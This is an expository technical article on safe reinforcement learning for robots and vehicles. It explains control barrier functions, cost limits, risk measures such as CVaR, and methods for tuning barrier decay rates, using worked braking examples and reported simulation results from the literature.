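# Fixed safety constraints in barrier-function and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning under real-world uncertainty

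## What barrier functions, cost limits and risk measures fix in advance

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines to do a task well while staying within safety limits. In most of this work, a designer chooses the limits before deployment and leaves them unchanged while the system runs. Such a *fixed constraint* may be a boundary the machine must never cross, a cap on the harm it may cause on average, or a set degree of aversion to bad outcomes. Each rests on assumptions about the conditions the machine will meet. A fixed constraint needlessly reduces performance if conditions are easier than the designer assumed, and protects less than the designer believes if they are harsher.

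In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the *state* of the system (for a warehouse robot, its position and speed), takes an *action*, and receives a number called the *reward* together with the next state. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions, often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor just below 1 that shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. The mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This objective includes safety only if someone writes it into the reward. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement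 Learning*, point out that an agent may take unsafe actions while it explores, in the hope of more reward later. Training often takes place in a simulator, and a mismatch between the simulator and reality is a further hazard.

### Barrier functions and the safety filter

Suppose the warehouse robot drives straight towards a wall and must stay at least one metre away from it. For each state x of the robot, let h(x) be its distance from the wall in metres, minus one. This value is positive when the robot is more than one metre away, zero at exactly one metre and negative when it is closer. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*. A designer wants this set to have *forward invariance*, which means that a system that starts inside the set stays inside it.

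Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics of barrier functions to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set with a smooth boundary is invariant exactly when h does not decrease at the boundary. In the 2000s, researchers verifying hybrid systems (systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching) arrived at much the same idea with *barrier certificates*, functions that prove that a given system never reaches an unsafe region. These certificates check a system whose behaviour is already settled, and control barrier functions extend the idea to systems whose behaviour a controller can influence through an input.

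Several early conditions demanded that h never fall anywhere in the safe set. That is safe but useless for the robot, which could then never move closer to the wall, even from fifty metres off. Ames and three co-authors, in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), called such conditions too restrictive in the interior of the set. The modern condition lets h fall, but ever more slowly as the boundary approaches:

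dh/dt ≥ −γ h

Far from the wall, h is large and the robot may close the gap quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not decrease, which is Nagumo's condition. A system that obeys the inequality satisfies h(t) ≥ h(0) e^(−γt), where γ is the *decay rate*, so h can approach zero but cannot fall below it. The general theory replaces γh, the simplest case, with any "extended class K function", a strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

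Ames and colleagues report that, for compact sets and under a regularity condition on the boundary, the general condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so if any controller can keep the system in the set, h satisfies the condition for some class K function. In that sense, the general condition is no more restrictive than it has to be. But the result doesn't specify which function to use, and once a designer fixes a single number γ, the condition can rule out safe actions.

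Digital controllers act in steps, and reinforcement learning does too, so most of the work on learned policies uses the discrete-time form:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) proves that this suffices by applying the inequality k times, which shows that h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)^k times its starting value, which is not negative. With γ = 0.2, a robot 5 metres inside the boundary may come no closer to it than 4 metres after one step, 3.2 after two and 2.56 after three. A smaller γ keeps the robot further back, and γ = 1 lets it reach the boundary in one step.

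In continuous time, γ is a rate per second and may exceed 1, but in discrete time it is a fraction per step, so the decay it allows per second depends on how often the controller acts. With γ = 0.2 and ten steps a second, h can shrink to about a tenth of its value in one second. With a hundred steps a second, it can fall almost to zero in that time. Sign conventions also vary between authors. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, define the safe set by h ≤ 0, which reverses every inequality.

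A *safety filter* puts the condition to work. The policy proposes an action, and the filter looks for the nearest action that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u(policy)‖² over the available actions u, subject to h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

If the robot's action is the distance it moves towards the wall in one step, then h(next) = h(now) − u and the condition becomes u ≤ γ h(now). When the robot is five metres inside the boundary and γ = 0.2, the filter shortens a proposed three-metre move to one metre and leaves a 0.6-metre move unchanged. Real systems have more dimensions, but in continuous time the barrier condition is linear in the action if the dynamics are too (engineers say "control-affine"). The search is then a quadratic program, which standard solvers handle in real time. The filter makes the smallest change to the current action but, as *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering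 with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) observes, does not account for the larger corrections that this may make necessary a few steps later.

A function that marks out the right region is a barrier function only if, at *every* state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the condition. For a robot with momentum, distance to the boundary alone does not meet this requirement, because a robot ten centimetres from the boundary and moving towards it at two metres a second cannot brake hard enough to stop in time. If the filter finds no permitted action, the system needs a *fallback action*, such as full braking, and the theorem's safety guarantee no longer applies.

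Everything above also assumes that the filter can compute h(next) or dh/dt, which requires a model of the system. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, state their guarantee explicitly for known deterministic dynamics. Ames and colleagues note that noise and modelling errors may push a system out of the safe set, but that a controller obeying the condition then drives it back, because the same inequality forces a negative h to rise towards zero. An older type, the reciprocal barrier function, grows to infinity at the boundary and has no meaning outside the safe set, so it offers no such recovery. However, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) explains that under model error a system can cross the boundary of an ordinary barrier without any obvious sign, such as an exploding control input.

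### Cost limits

A second tradition leaves single actions alone and limits the total harm a policy does. The *constrained Markov decision process*, for which safe reinforcement learning papers usually cite Eitan Altman's book of 1999, adds a safety cost c to the ordinary model, for instance 1 for every step the robot spends inside the one-metre zone and 0 otherwise. The policy must then solve

maximise E[ Σ β^t r(t) ] subject to E[ Σ β^t c(t) ] ≤ d

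where r is the reward, β the discount factor and d the *cost limit*. The symbol E stands for the expectation, the average over all the ways an episode can go. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the popularity of this form to the fact that cost has the same structure as reward. An algorithm can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual, adjusting the multiple until the policy meets the limit.

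A limit on expected cost can admit policies that violate a constraint in very different ways. Suppose the robot's *clipping* policy enters the forbidden zone in one run out of ten and leaves after a single step, while its *stalling* policy enters in only one run out of a hundred but gets stuck there for ten steps. Without discounting, both have an expected cost of 0.1, so a cost limit of 0.1 admits them both.

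A *chance constraint* limits something else, the probability that the system enters an unsafe state at any time in the episode:

P(some state in the episode is unsafe) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.05, this admits the stalling policy, which errs in 1% of runs, and rejects the clipping policy, which errs in 10%. A strict per-step limit requires c(t) ≤ 0 at every step with probability one, so it rejects both. Wachi and colleagues class barrier functions as per-step limits. They also describe a weaker version that bounds only the *expected* cost at each step, so "at every step" in a paper's abstract can refer to either guarantee.

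The probability of at least one unsafe step never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore guarantee a chance constraint of at most 1% for any violation by setting an undiscounted cost limit of 0.01, provided the policy meets that limit. The bound is exact for the clipping policy (a 10% chance and 0.1 expected unsafe steps) but overstates the stalling policy's chance of a violation tenfold.

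*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the conversion into the cost. For an episode of T + 1 states, it assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe state. The total is then the number of unsafe states minus δ, and requiring an expected total of at most zero guarantees the chance constraint. With discounting, this is no longer exact, because later violations count for less. At β = 0.99, a violation at step 200 has about 0.13 times the weight of one at the start. The paper bounds the resulting excess by a term proportional to δT(1 − β), and a slightly tighter limit removes it. Even so, many policies that satisfy the chance constraint fail the cost constraint.

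The cost limit also differs from a barrier in when it acts. A safety filter checks each action as the machine runs, whereas in the standard constrained process the limit shapes the policy during training and nothing enforces it afterwards. Yun and colleagues note that policies trained by constrained optimisation may perform well empirically but have no formal guarantee of satisfying the constraint. Kushwaha and Biron point out that a bound on expected cost does not by itself keep each trajectory inside the safe set.

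### Risk-sensitive objectives

Averages hide rare disasters, and risk-sensitive methods change what the average is taken over, or how heavily bad outcomes weigh in it. Let Z be the total cost of an episode, a random number. The most popular measure is *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average of Z over the worst fraction α of cases. That fraction is the *risk level*, and a smaller α means more caution. In the form that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced,

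CVaR(Z) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[ max(Z − ν, 0) ] }

The minimising ν is the *value at risk*, the threshold that the cost exceeds in at most a fraction α of cases. The second term includes only the excess above this threshold, and dividing by α averages it over the tail.

At α = 0.05, the clipping policy has a CVaR of 1 and the stalling policy has a CVaR of 2, so CVaR favors the clipping policy, which the chance constraint ruled out. The stalling policy fails in one run in a hundred at a cost of ten, so the worst 5% of runs include all its failures and have an average cost of 2. Value at risk at the same level is 0 for the stalling policy and 1 for the clipping policy, because it doesn't measure how large the costs are beyond its threshold. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean cost, which is the same for both policies.

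Risk can serve as the objective or as a constraint. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, minimise the ordinary expected cost of a task while requiring the CVaR of a separate safety cost to stay below a tolerance, which leaves the designer with a risk level *and* a limit to choose. Anyone who takes numbers from such papers should check the convention. In their formula α is a confidence level and the tail is the worst 1 − α, so their 0.95 corresponds to a risk level of 0.05 here. (Their own text calls the tail the "α-fraction", which does not match the formula.)

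The *exponential* or *entropic* criterion is older. Howard and Matheson studied it in 1972 in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which optimises the "certain equivalent" of a random reward, meaning the sure amount a decision-maker would accept in its place. For costs it reads

ρ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[ exp(θZ) ], with θ > 0

The exponential inflates large costs before the averaging, and the logarithm brings the result back to the scale of the cost. As θ goes to zero, the criterion becomes the plain expectation. For small θ it is close to the mean plus θ/2 times the variance, and for very large θ it approaches the worst case. At θ = 0.1 the stalling policy scores 0.17 and the clipping policy 0.10, but at θ = 1 they score 5.4 and 0.16. Unlike α, the aversion parameter θ has units, so switching from dollars to cents without changing θ makes the controller a hundred times more averse to the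 same loss. Chow and colleagues note that this parameter is often hard to choose.

With either measure, unlike with a plain expectation, the designer must choose when to apply it. *Whole-episode risk* applies the measure once, to the total cost. *Step-by-step risk* applies it at every step, to the immediate cost plus the remaining risk. Suppose there are two steps, each with an independent 10% chance of costing 1, and α = 0.1. The whole-episode CVaR is 1.1, because a double failure is rare even within the worst tenth of cases. The step-by-step CVaR is more cautious, at 2, because the worst tenth of cases at each step contains only failures, and the two costs add up.

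Designers accept this because step-by-step risk is *time consistent*. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines this roughly as meaning that if two plans incur the same cost now and one is no riskier from the next step on, that plan is also no riskier today. Whole-episode CVaR can violate this, so a plan that looks best at the start can look wrong later even though nothing unexpected has happened. The violation also blocks the usual backward recursion that makes reinforcement learning tractable. The entropic criterion avoids the dilemma because applying it in stages gives the same answer as applying it once. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), under fairly general assumptions it is the only measure with this property that depends solely on the distribution of outcomes, if its two limits, the expectation and the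 worst case, are included. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that practitioners still often prefer value at risk or CVaR.

The literature calls whole-episode risk "static" and step-by-step risk "dynamic", which is misleading because neither term indicates whether the risk level stays fixed. A *static risk measure* applies to a single random outcome, and an operator can change its α between episodes. A controller can use a dynamic measure with α = 0.05 at every step for years, which is a fixed constraint. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) mentions a result by Godin that, under technical conditions, optimising a static CVaR with one constant level amounts to following a step-by-step CVaR whose level *varies* over time.

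### What stays fixed, and three ways for it to be wrong

A designer who uses any of these methods has settled more than the headline number.

| Method | Fixed before deployment | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier function with safety filter | The safe set (through h), the model that predicts h(next), the decay rate γ | The prediction is right, and a permitted action exists at every state in the set |
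| Constrained Markov decision process | The cost function, the cost limit d, the discount factor, the simulator or data used in training | The policy met the limit, and costs in use follow the same distribution as in training |
| Risk-sensitive objective | The risk measure, the risk level α or aversion θ, the choice of whole-episode or step-by-step risk, the simulator or data used in training | Bad outcomes in use are as frequent and as severe as in training |

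Papers often use "uncertainty" for anything that can violate these assumptions. Distinguishing three kinds is useful because they require different fixes.

*Model error* is a difference between the real dynamics and those assumed in the design. Suppose the floor slopes and the robot rolls 0.1 metres towards the wall at every step, which the model omits. The filter then consistently approves moves that take the robot slightly too far towards the wall. If the policy keeps pressing forward with γ = 0.2, the robot settles half a metre beyond the boundary, where the filter's correction of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 metres per step cancels the roll. The recovery property that Ames and colleagues describe still operates, but it leaves the robot permanently outside the safe set.

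*Random disturbance* is noise that would remain even if the model were exact, such as a gust of wind or a wheel that occasionally slips. It breaks the assumption that one action leads to one next state. If the disturbance has a known bound, a designer can tighten the barrier condition to cover it. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robust formulations that do this for both bounded disturbance and bounded model mismatch. If the disturbance has no bound, as with Gaussian noise, no action can guarantee h(next) ≥ 0, and a designer can only guarantee a probability that it holds. Cost limits and risk measures can handle random disturbance because they average over it from the start.

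*Changing conditions*, which the literature calls nonstationarity, are dynamics or hazards that differ between training and use or shift during use. If a new shelf appears in the warehouse, the filter will let the robot drive into it, even with a perfect model of the robot and negligible noise, because h measures only the distance to the wall. Changing conditions can also make a policy exceed its cost limit. If a smoother floor makes the stalling policy get stuck in three runs out of a hundred instead of one, its expected cost rises from 0.1 to 0.3, three times the limit, although the policy and the limit are unchanged.

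A single bad run is not enough to determine whether the model, a disturbance or a change in conditions was at fault. Repeated runs under the same conditions help. An error that keeps its sign and size points to the model, scatter around the prediction points to disturbance, and an error that grows from week to week suggests that the conditions have changed. These patterns can still be misleading if the data are pooled. For example, if only one aisle slopes, the resulting error will look like scatter in data from the whole warehouse.

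## Writing the barrier and choosing how fast the system may approach it

The warehouse robot chose how far to move at each step, but a car has momentum, so its barrier function must include speed as well as distance. It also needs a value for how hard the car can brake. The designer must also choose the decay rate γ. Both numbers usually stay fixed, and either can be too high or too low.

### A barrier for a braking car

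Take a car travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. If full braking takes b metres per second off its speed every second, the car needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. The distance left over after an emergency stop makes a good barrier function:

h = gap − v²/(2b)

At h = 0, full braking brings the car to rest exactly at the obstacle. Differentiating h shows what the filter requires before that point. The gap shrinks by v metres every second, while braking at a rate a shortens the stopping distance by v·a/b metres every second, so dh/dt = −v + v·a/b. The barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −γh then becomes

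a ≥ b (1 − γh/v)

Far from the obstacle, the right-hand side is negative, so the filter requires no braking. On the boundary, it equals b, which is full braking. It never exceeds b inside the safe set, so every state there has at least one permitted action, full braking. This holds only if b is the correct value for the system's maximum braking.

With b = 6 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, the boundary lies 33.3 metres from the obstacle. A car that holds its speed until the boundary and then brakes fully stops just as it reaches the obstacle. On a wet road, where it can brake at only 3.5 m/s², the same car needs 57.1 metres to stop but has only 33.3. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 3.5 × 33.3), or about 12.9 m/s (46 km/h), with 42% of its original kinetic energy.

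The fault becomes detectable when the brakes come on. The filter commands 6 m/s² but the car decelerates at only 3.5 m/s², and the computed h immediately drops below zero. By then, the car already has 24 metres less room than it needs.

A designer who assumes braking of 3.5 m/s² instead avoids the crash, but at 20 m/s the car then keeps at least 57.1 metres on every road, 71% more than it needs on a dry one. The excess distance grows with the square of the speed, from 24 metres at 20 m/s to 54 metres at 30 m/s. With an intermediate value of b = 4.5 m/s², the car keeps a third more distance than a dry road requires and still hits the obstacle at 9.4 m/s on a wet one.

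### What the decay rate decides

The effect of γ is easiest to see on a machine that sets its speed directly and can stop at once. If h is its distance from the boundary, the condition dh/dt ≥ −γh caps its approach speed at γh. Closing from 10 metres to 1 metre then takes at least ln(10)/γ seconds, which is 11.5 seconds at γ = 0.2 per second and 2.3 seconds at γ = 1 per second. Going from 1 metre to 10 centimetres takes at least as long again. Because this machine can stop at once, a lower γ slows its approach without making it safer.

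The car is different because its brakes are limited. By the inequality above, the filter starts to require braking when h falls to v/γ. At 20 m/s with b = 6, that happens 53.3 metres from the obstacle if γ = 1 and 133.3 metres away if γ = 0.2. As γ grows, this distance falls towards 33.3 metres, and the car brakes later and harder.

Early braking also partly covers for a wrong value of b. Return to the wet road, with the barrier still assuming 6 m/s². The impact speed of 12.9 m/s belongs to a car that does nothing until the boundary. With γ = 1 the car has already lost some speed by then and hits at about 9 m/s. With γ = 0.35 it doesn't hit at all, because it starts slowing about 90 metres out, and when the filter first demands more than the tyres can give, 3.5 m/s² is still enough to stop in the remaining distance. (The general condition is that γ be no more than twice the true braking rate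 divided by the speed.)

A cautious decay rate can therefore hide a bad braking figure. A team testing this car at 20 m/s on a wet track would see it stop every time and might conclude that b = 6 is fine. At 30 m/s, with the same settings, the car would collide at about 5 m/s. The next section covers margins for a wrong model, which handle such errors more explicitly.

Kim, Kee and Panagou (2026), in *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, measured the trade-off in simulation. They ran a wheeled robot, two models of a quadrotor drone and a car-like vehicle among obstacles, with 100 trials for each controller. With low fixed rates, 0 to 1% of trials failed, either in a collision or because no permitted action remained, and successful trials took 20 to 31 seconds on average. High fixed rates cut the average to between 4 and 12 seconds, but 4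 to 84% of trials failed. These averages make the high rates look better than they are because they exclude failed trials. The car-like vehicle's average of 4.2 seconds, for example, comes from only the 16 trials that succeeded.

Even controllers that learn almost everything else often keep this number fixed. In *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train neural networks to represent both the unknown dynamics and the barrier function, but they hold constant the factor (1 − γ in the notation used here) that limits how fast the expected barrier value may fall.

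### When the filter controls acceleration

Suppose a designer leaves speed out of the barrier and uses h = gap. Then dh/dt = −v, which does not contain the acceleration, so the filter's braking at any instant cannot change whether the condition −v ≥ −γh holds at that instant. Control engineers say this h has *relative degree* two because one must differentiate it twice before the input appears.

*High-order barrier functions* solve this by treating the ordinary barrier condition as a second barrier. Define

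ψ = dh/dt + k₁h

and require dψ/dt ≥ −k₂ψ. If ψ starts at or above zero, it stays there. That means h obeys the ordinary condition with decay rate k₁, so h stays at or above zero as well. A system of relative degree three needs another layer, and so on. Each layer has its own decay rate.

Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Auxiliary-Variable Adaptive Control Barrier Functions*, work through the case of one car following another. For a stationary obstacle their formulas reduce to ψ = k₁·gap − v and

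braking ≥ k₁v − k₂ψ

On the boundary ψ = 0, the filter requires braking of k₁v. With k₁ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s, that is 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, but the car can brake at no more than 6 m/s². To stay within that limit at this speed, k₁ must be at most 0.3. But ψ ≥ 0 then keeps the car at least 20/0.3 = 66.7 metres away, twice its stopping distance. The barrier makes the permitted speed proportional to the gap, whereas the highest speed from which the car can stop in time grows only with the square root of the gap.

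In a high-order barrier, the decay rates determine both how fast the system may approach the constraint and which states count as safe. Kim and colleagues call the set of these states the *inner safe set* and point out that changing the rates changes both this set and the permitted actions. A rate that works at one speed can fail at another. For example, k₁ = 0.3 is just feasible at 20 m/s but can require 9 m/s² at 30 m/s.

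When a machine has several inputs, a standard high-order barrier may also leave some of them out. Liu and colleagues consider a vehicle with two inputs, a driving force and an angular acceleration that turns it. The force appears in the second derivative of the vehicle's distance from an obstacle, but the angular acceleration appears only in the third. The standard barrier stops at the second derivative, so the filter can brake the vehicle but cannot steer it around the obstacle. Liu and colleagues multiply the barrier by a positive function of speed and turn rate so that both inputs appear in the same condition.

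### When no action is allowed, or the machine stops moving

A filter can have no action available because a constraint exceeds the brakes' limits or because two constraints conflict. For example, if a lorry is close behind the car, the barrier for the obstacle ahead may require braking of at least 4 m/s², while the barrier for the lorry permits at most 3 m/s². The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it could easily meet either constraint alone, but no single value satisfies both.

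When this failure occurs, the solver returns an *infeasible* status for the quadratic program, often while h is still comfortably positive and well before anything dangerous happens. The car's next move then depends on its fallback action. The worst fallback is to hand control back to the policy, because the filter had to correct the action the policy proposed. A designer who logs only the minimum of h will miss the problem in every run that ends well.

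A long record of feasible steps is weak evidence that the next step will be feasible. Liu and colleagues explain that digital filters solve the program at one sampling time and hold the input constant until the next. The vehicle may end that interval in a state where the barrier condition and the input limits conflict. It can also violate the barrier condition during the interval, because the filter checks the condition only at the sampling times.

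The usual repair is a *slack variable* σ ≥ 0, which loosens the condition by an amount the solver chooses:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now) − σ

The designer multiplies the slack σ by a large weight and adds it to the quantity that the solver minimises. The program now always has a solution if the barrier conditions were the only obstacle, but violations of those conditions are penalised rather than prevented. If h is zero now, σ = 0.5 permits a move half a metre past the boundary. With a large enough weight, the solver uses slack only when it has no alternative, but the guarantee mattered most in those situations.

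In *Safe model-based Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control and Control Barrier Functions*, Dzhumageldyev, Airaldi and Dabiri (2025) add slack to the barrier condition because they cannot guarantee that it stays feasible with limited inputs. In their test with moving obstacles, the weight on the slack was 20⁷ (1.28 billion), yet before training the controller still drove through an obstacle on two consecutive steps. After training, it slowed earlier and stayed outside the obstacle. The slack let training continue through mistakes, which is useful in a simulator, but on a real machine each of those steps would have been a collision. Where several constraints compete, a designer can at least choose which one to relax, for instance by allowing slack on the distance to the lorry but none on the distance to the obstacle ahead.

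The opposite failure is a machine that stays safe but stops making progress. Suppose a robot commands its own velocity and heads straight for a goal behind a long wall. When it reaches the boundary, the filter removes the part of the proposed velocity that points into the wall and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot slides sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole proposed velocity points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If nudged sideways, it slides back. At a round pillar, such a resting point is unstable, and a small nudge is enough for the robot to get around. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada showed that quadratic programs built on barrier functions can introduce stable resting points away from the goal, like the one at the wall.

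A stall triggers no alarm, because the solver works normally and h never goes negative. The sign of a stall is that the policy keeps proposing motion while the filter returns almost none. Some of the runs reported by Kim and colleagues may have stalled this way. With one baseline controller, the simpler drone failed in 9% of trials and reached the goal in none, so in the other 91% it neither crashed nor arrived before time ran out. In some of those trials, the drone may have been slow rather than stuck.

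Looking further ahead helps a stalled robot, but raising γ does not, because h is zero at the boundary and so γh is zero for every γ. With a one-step planning horizon, the untrained controller of Dzhumageldyev and colleagues drove straight up to an obstacle and then slid along its edge. After training, it turned aside well before the obstacle and reached the goal in fewer steps.

### Tuning the decay rate while the system runs

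Varying the rate could avoid both the time a low rate wastes in open space and the failures of a high rate near obstacles, but it is hard to show that the filter will still have a permitted action later. Most proofs in this literature establish *pointwise* feasibility, meaning that a permitted action exists at the current state. Safety over a whole run needs *recursive* feasibility, meaning that the chosen action leads to a state from which another permitted action exists, and so on indefinitely.

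The simplest version, the *optimal-decay* barrier, lets the solver choose the rate together with the action and penalizes departures from a preferred rate. If the rate has no upper limit, the solver can always satisfy the condition while the barrier value is above zero, because multiplying that value by a large enough rate makes up for any shortfall in braking.

Tuning the rate can make the program feasible without preventing a collision. Suppose the car is 21 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s, and the high-order barrier uses k₁ = 1. Then ψ = 1, and with k₂ = 1 the filter requires braking of 19 m/s². Raising k₂ to 14 lowers the requirement to 6 m/s², which the car can just meet, so the program becomes feasible. But even under full braking ψ falls by 14 per second. It reaches zero after about 0.07 seconds, and then no value of k₂ makes the program feasible. The car hits the obstacle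 because it needs 33.3 metres to stop and has only 21.

Parwana and Panagou proposed a more careful approach, *rate-tunable* barrier functions. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, the decay rates change over time according to a rule, and the theory gives conditions on that rule under which at least one action always satisfies all the constraints. This directly addresses the example of the car between the obstacle and the lorry. However, Kim and colleagues describe finding a systematic way to construct such a rule as an open problem.

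### Adding auxiliary variables

The auxiliary-variable method of Liu and colleagues changes the rate indirectly. It multiplies the barrier by a positive quantity A(t) that itself varies. Applying the ordinary condition with rate k to the product A·h and dividing by A gives

dh/dt ≥ −(k + A′/A) h

where A′ is the rate of change of A. The effective decay rate is k + A′/A, so a growing A loosens the constraint and a shrinking A tightens it. If A shrinks fast enough, the effective rate becomes negative and the machine has to back away from the boundary. An older method multiplies the rate itself by a variable penalty. It needs several extra constraints to keep that penalty small, and Liu and colleagues introduced A partly to avoid having to tune them.

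The solver chooses how A changes, with no upper limit, so the program has a solution whenever the last intermediate barrier (ψ in the car example) is strictly positive. Liu and colleagues prove this under a condition on how the auxiliary input enters the constraints. They also acknowledge that satisfying the final condition doesn't ensure that ψ stays positive, because the auxiliary input is unlimited. The method therefore doesn't enforce the condition on which its guarantee of a permitted action depends.

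To keep ψ positive in practice, they add a tuning routine. In one test, when ψ drops to a threshold of 0.1, the routine goes back eight time steps (0.8 seconds) and adjusts the target for the auxiliary input by gradient ascent, in up to ten passes. This is possible in simulation, but a vehicle on a road can only rewind a prediction of its own future, so the method again depends on an accurate model.

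In a deliberately hard test, a vehicle moving at 2 m/s headed straight for the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre, starting 2 to 3 metres from that centre. It could accelerate or brake at 5 m/s². With a standard high-order barrier, the program became infeasible before the vehicle reached its target, whichever decay rates were tested. One auxiliary variable tuned by hand succeeded in some cases and failed in others. With both rates at 10, for example, the program became infeasible after 1.2 seconds. Two auxiliary variables, or one with the tuning routine, brought the vehicle to its target in every case tested. These are a few selected trajectories with a known model, so they show that the method can work but not how often it would fail.

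Liu and colleagues also simulated car following with a braking limit that shrinks over time, as it might on a slippery road. Their controller braked earlier when the limit was tighter and kept a safe distance. However, the filter received the current limit as an input. The auxiliary variable would not help if that input were 6 m/s² and the car could not actually brake that hard. When the limit depends on the road or the weather, the controller needs a source of information about it, which a later section covers.

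### Learning the rate from data

Kim and colleagues use neural networks to evaluate candidate rates, whereas many earlier learning methods train a network to output the best rate directly and don't check the result. Their controller samples a batch of rates close to the current one and discards any for which the machine is already outside the corresponding inner safe set. For each remaining rate, three networks predict how close the machine would come to violating its constraints over a planning horizon and how much progress it would make.

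A candidate must pass two tests. First, the three networks' predictions must roughly agree, since wide disagreement suggests that the situation is unlike their training data (*epistemic* uncertainty). Second, the CVaR of the predicted risk, at a risk level of 0.05, must be acceptable even for the network that gives the highest value. This test accounts for the scatter in outcomes that more data would not remove (*aleatoric* uncertainty). The controller applies the passing candidate with the best predicted progress.

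The safety argument is that each accepted rate is valid for the length of the prediction horizon and the controller replaces it before that time runs out, so the machine always operates under a valid rate. This assumes that the search finds a valid rate at every update, but the argument doesn't prove that one will exist. It also assumes that the networks' predictions are correct.

Kim and colleagues set the threshold for the agreement test with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses held-out data, here 200,000 simulated trajectories for each vehicle. Their theorem guarantees that at least 95% of new trajectories from the training distribution will stay under the threshold throughout. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often the networks agree on a wrong answer in unfamiliar ones, which is the error that matters for safety.

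The simulated results are still good. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials that failed, the percentage that reached the goal, and the average time of the successful trials.

| Controller | Wheeled robot | Drone, two dimensions | Drone, three dimensions | Car-like vehicle, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed rate | 0 / 100 / 31.1 s | 1 / 99 / 29.2 s | 0 / 100 / 24.6 s | 0 / 85 / 19.9 s |
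| High fixed rate | 39 / 61 / 10.3 s | 4 / 85 / 11.6 s | 21 / 79 / 12.5 s | 84 / 16 / 4.2 s |
| Optimal decay, one step ahead | 39 / 36 / 32.3 s | 9 / 0 / none | not run | 21 / 79 / 5.2 s |
| Optimal decay, planning ahead | 0 / 100 / 29.2 s | 4 / 96 / 28.6 s | 0 / 100 / 22.7 s | not run |
| Learned rate, nearest obstacles only | 11 / 89 / 23.9 s | 11 / 89 / 16.2 s | 2 / 95 / 17.0 s | 2 / 98 / 8.6 s |
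| Learned rate, all observed obstacles | 0 / 100 / 10.8 s | 0 / 100 / 16.8 s | 0 / 100 / 15.1 s | 1 / 99 / 9.8 s |

The full method was about as safe as the low fixed rate and 1.6 to 2.9 times as fast. Optimal decay avoided most failures only when combined with planning, and that combination was barely faster than the low fixed rate. No failures in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, so the learned rate may be less safe than it appears in the tables.

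The table's two versions of the learned rate use the same two uncertainty tests and differ only in whether the networks receive information about all observed obstacles or just the nearest ones. The version limited to the nearest obstacles failed in 11% of trials on two of the vehicles, so the tests evidently did not catch the errors caused by the missing information.

Kim and colleagues also simulated an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically but cruises on wings. It approached an obstacle at 20 m/s before landing. With a low fixed rate, the aircraft made a long detour upwards and flew for 13.5 seconds, and with a high one it collided. The learned rate stayed low while the aircraft was fast and rose once it had slowed, so the aircraft passed under the obstacle and landed after about 10 seconds. All this evidence comes from simulation, and Kim and colleagues note that hardware would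 add sensing errors, unmodelled dynamics and computing delays.

Dzhumageldyev and colleagues use reinforcement learning within *model predictive control*, which plans several steps ahead with a model, applies the first action and then plans again. They compare three designs. The first keeps the optimal-decay barrier and uses reinforcement learning to choose the preferred rate and the penalty for leaving it. The second replaces both with a neural network that computes the rate from the predicted state. The third uses a *recurrent* network, which keeps a memory between steps and can therefore respond to how an obstacle has been moving.

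With one stationary obstacle, training reduced the total cost of a run by about 70%, from 21,712 to 7,156 for the optimal-decay design and from 21,892 to 6,627 for the neural network. Training adjusted both the decay rates and the *terminal cost*, which the planner assigns to where its plan ends. In the optimal-decay design, the learned rate and penalty hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement must have come from the terminal cost. The neural network's rates varied sensibly, falling near the obstacle and rising afterwards, but no run combined a fixed rate with a trained terminal cost, so it is unclear how much the varying rates contributed.

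With two moving obstacles and one stationary one, the recurrent network reached a cost of 14,026, compared with 15,194 for the ordinary network, and needed about 170 fewer training episodes. The system also passed closer to the obstacle with the recurrent network. Neither design has been proven to always leave a permitted action, so both keep the slack variable.

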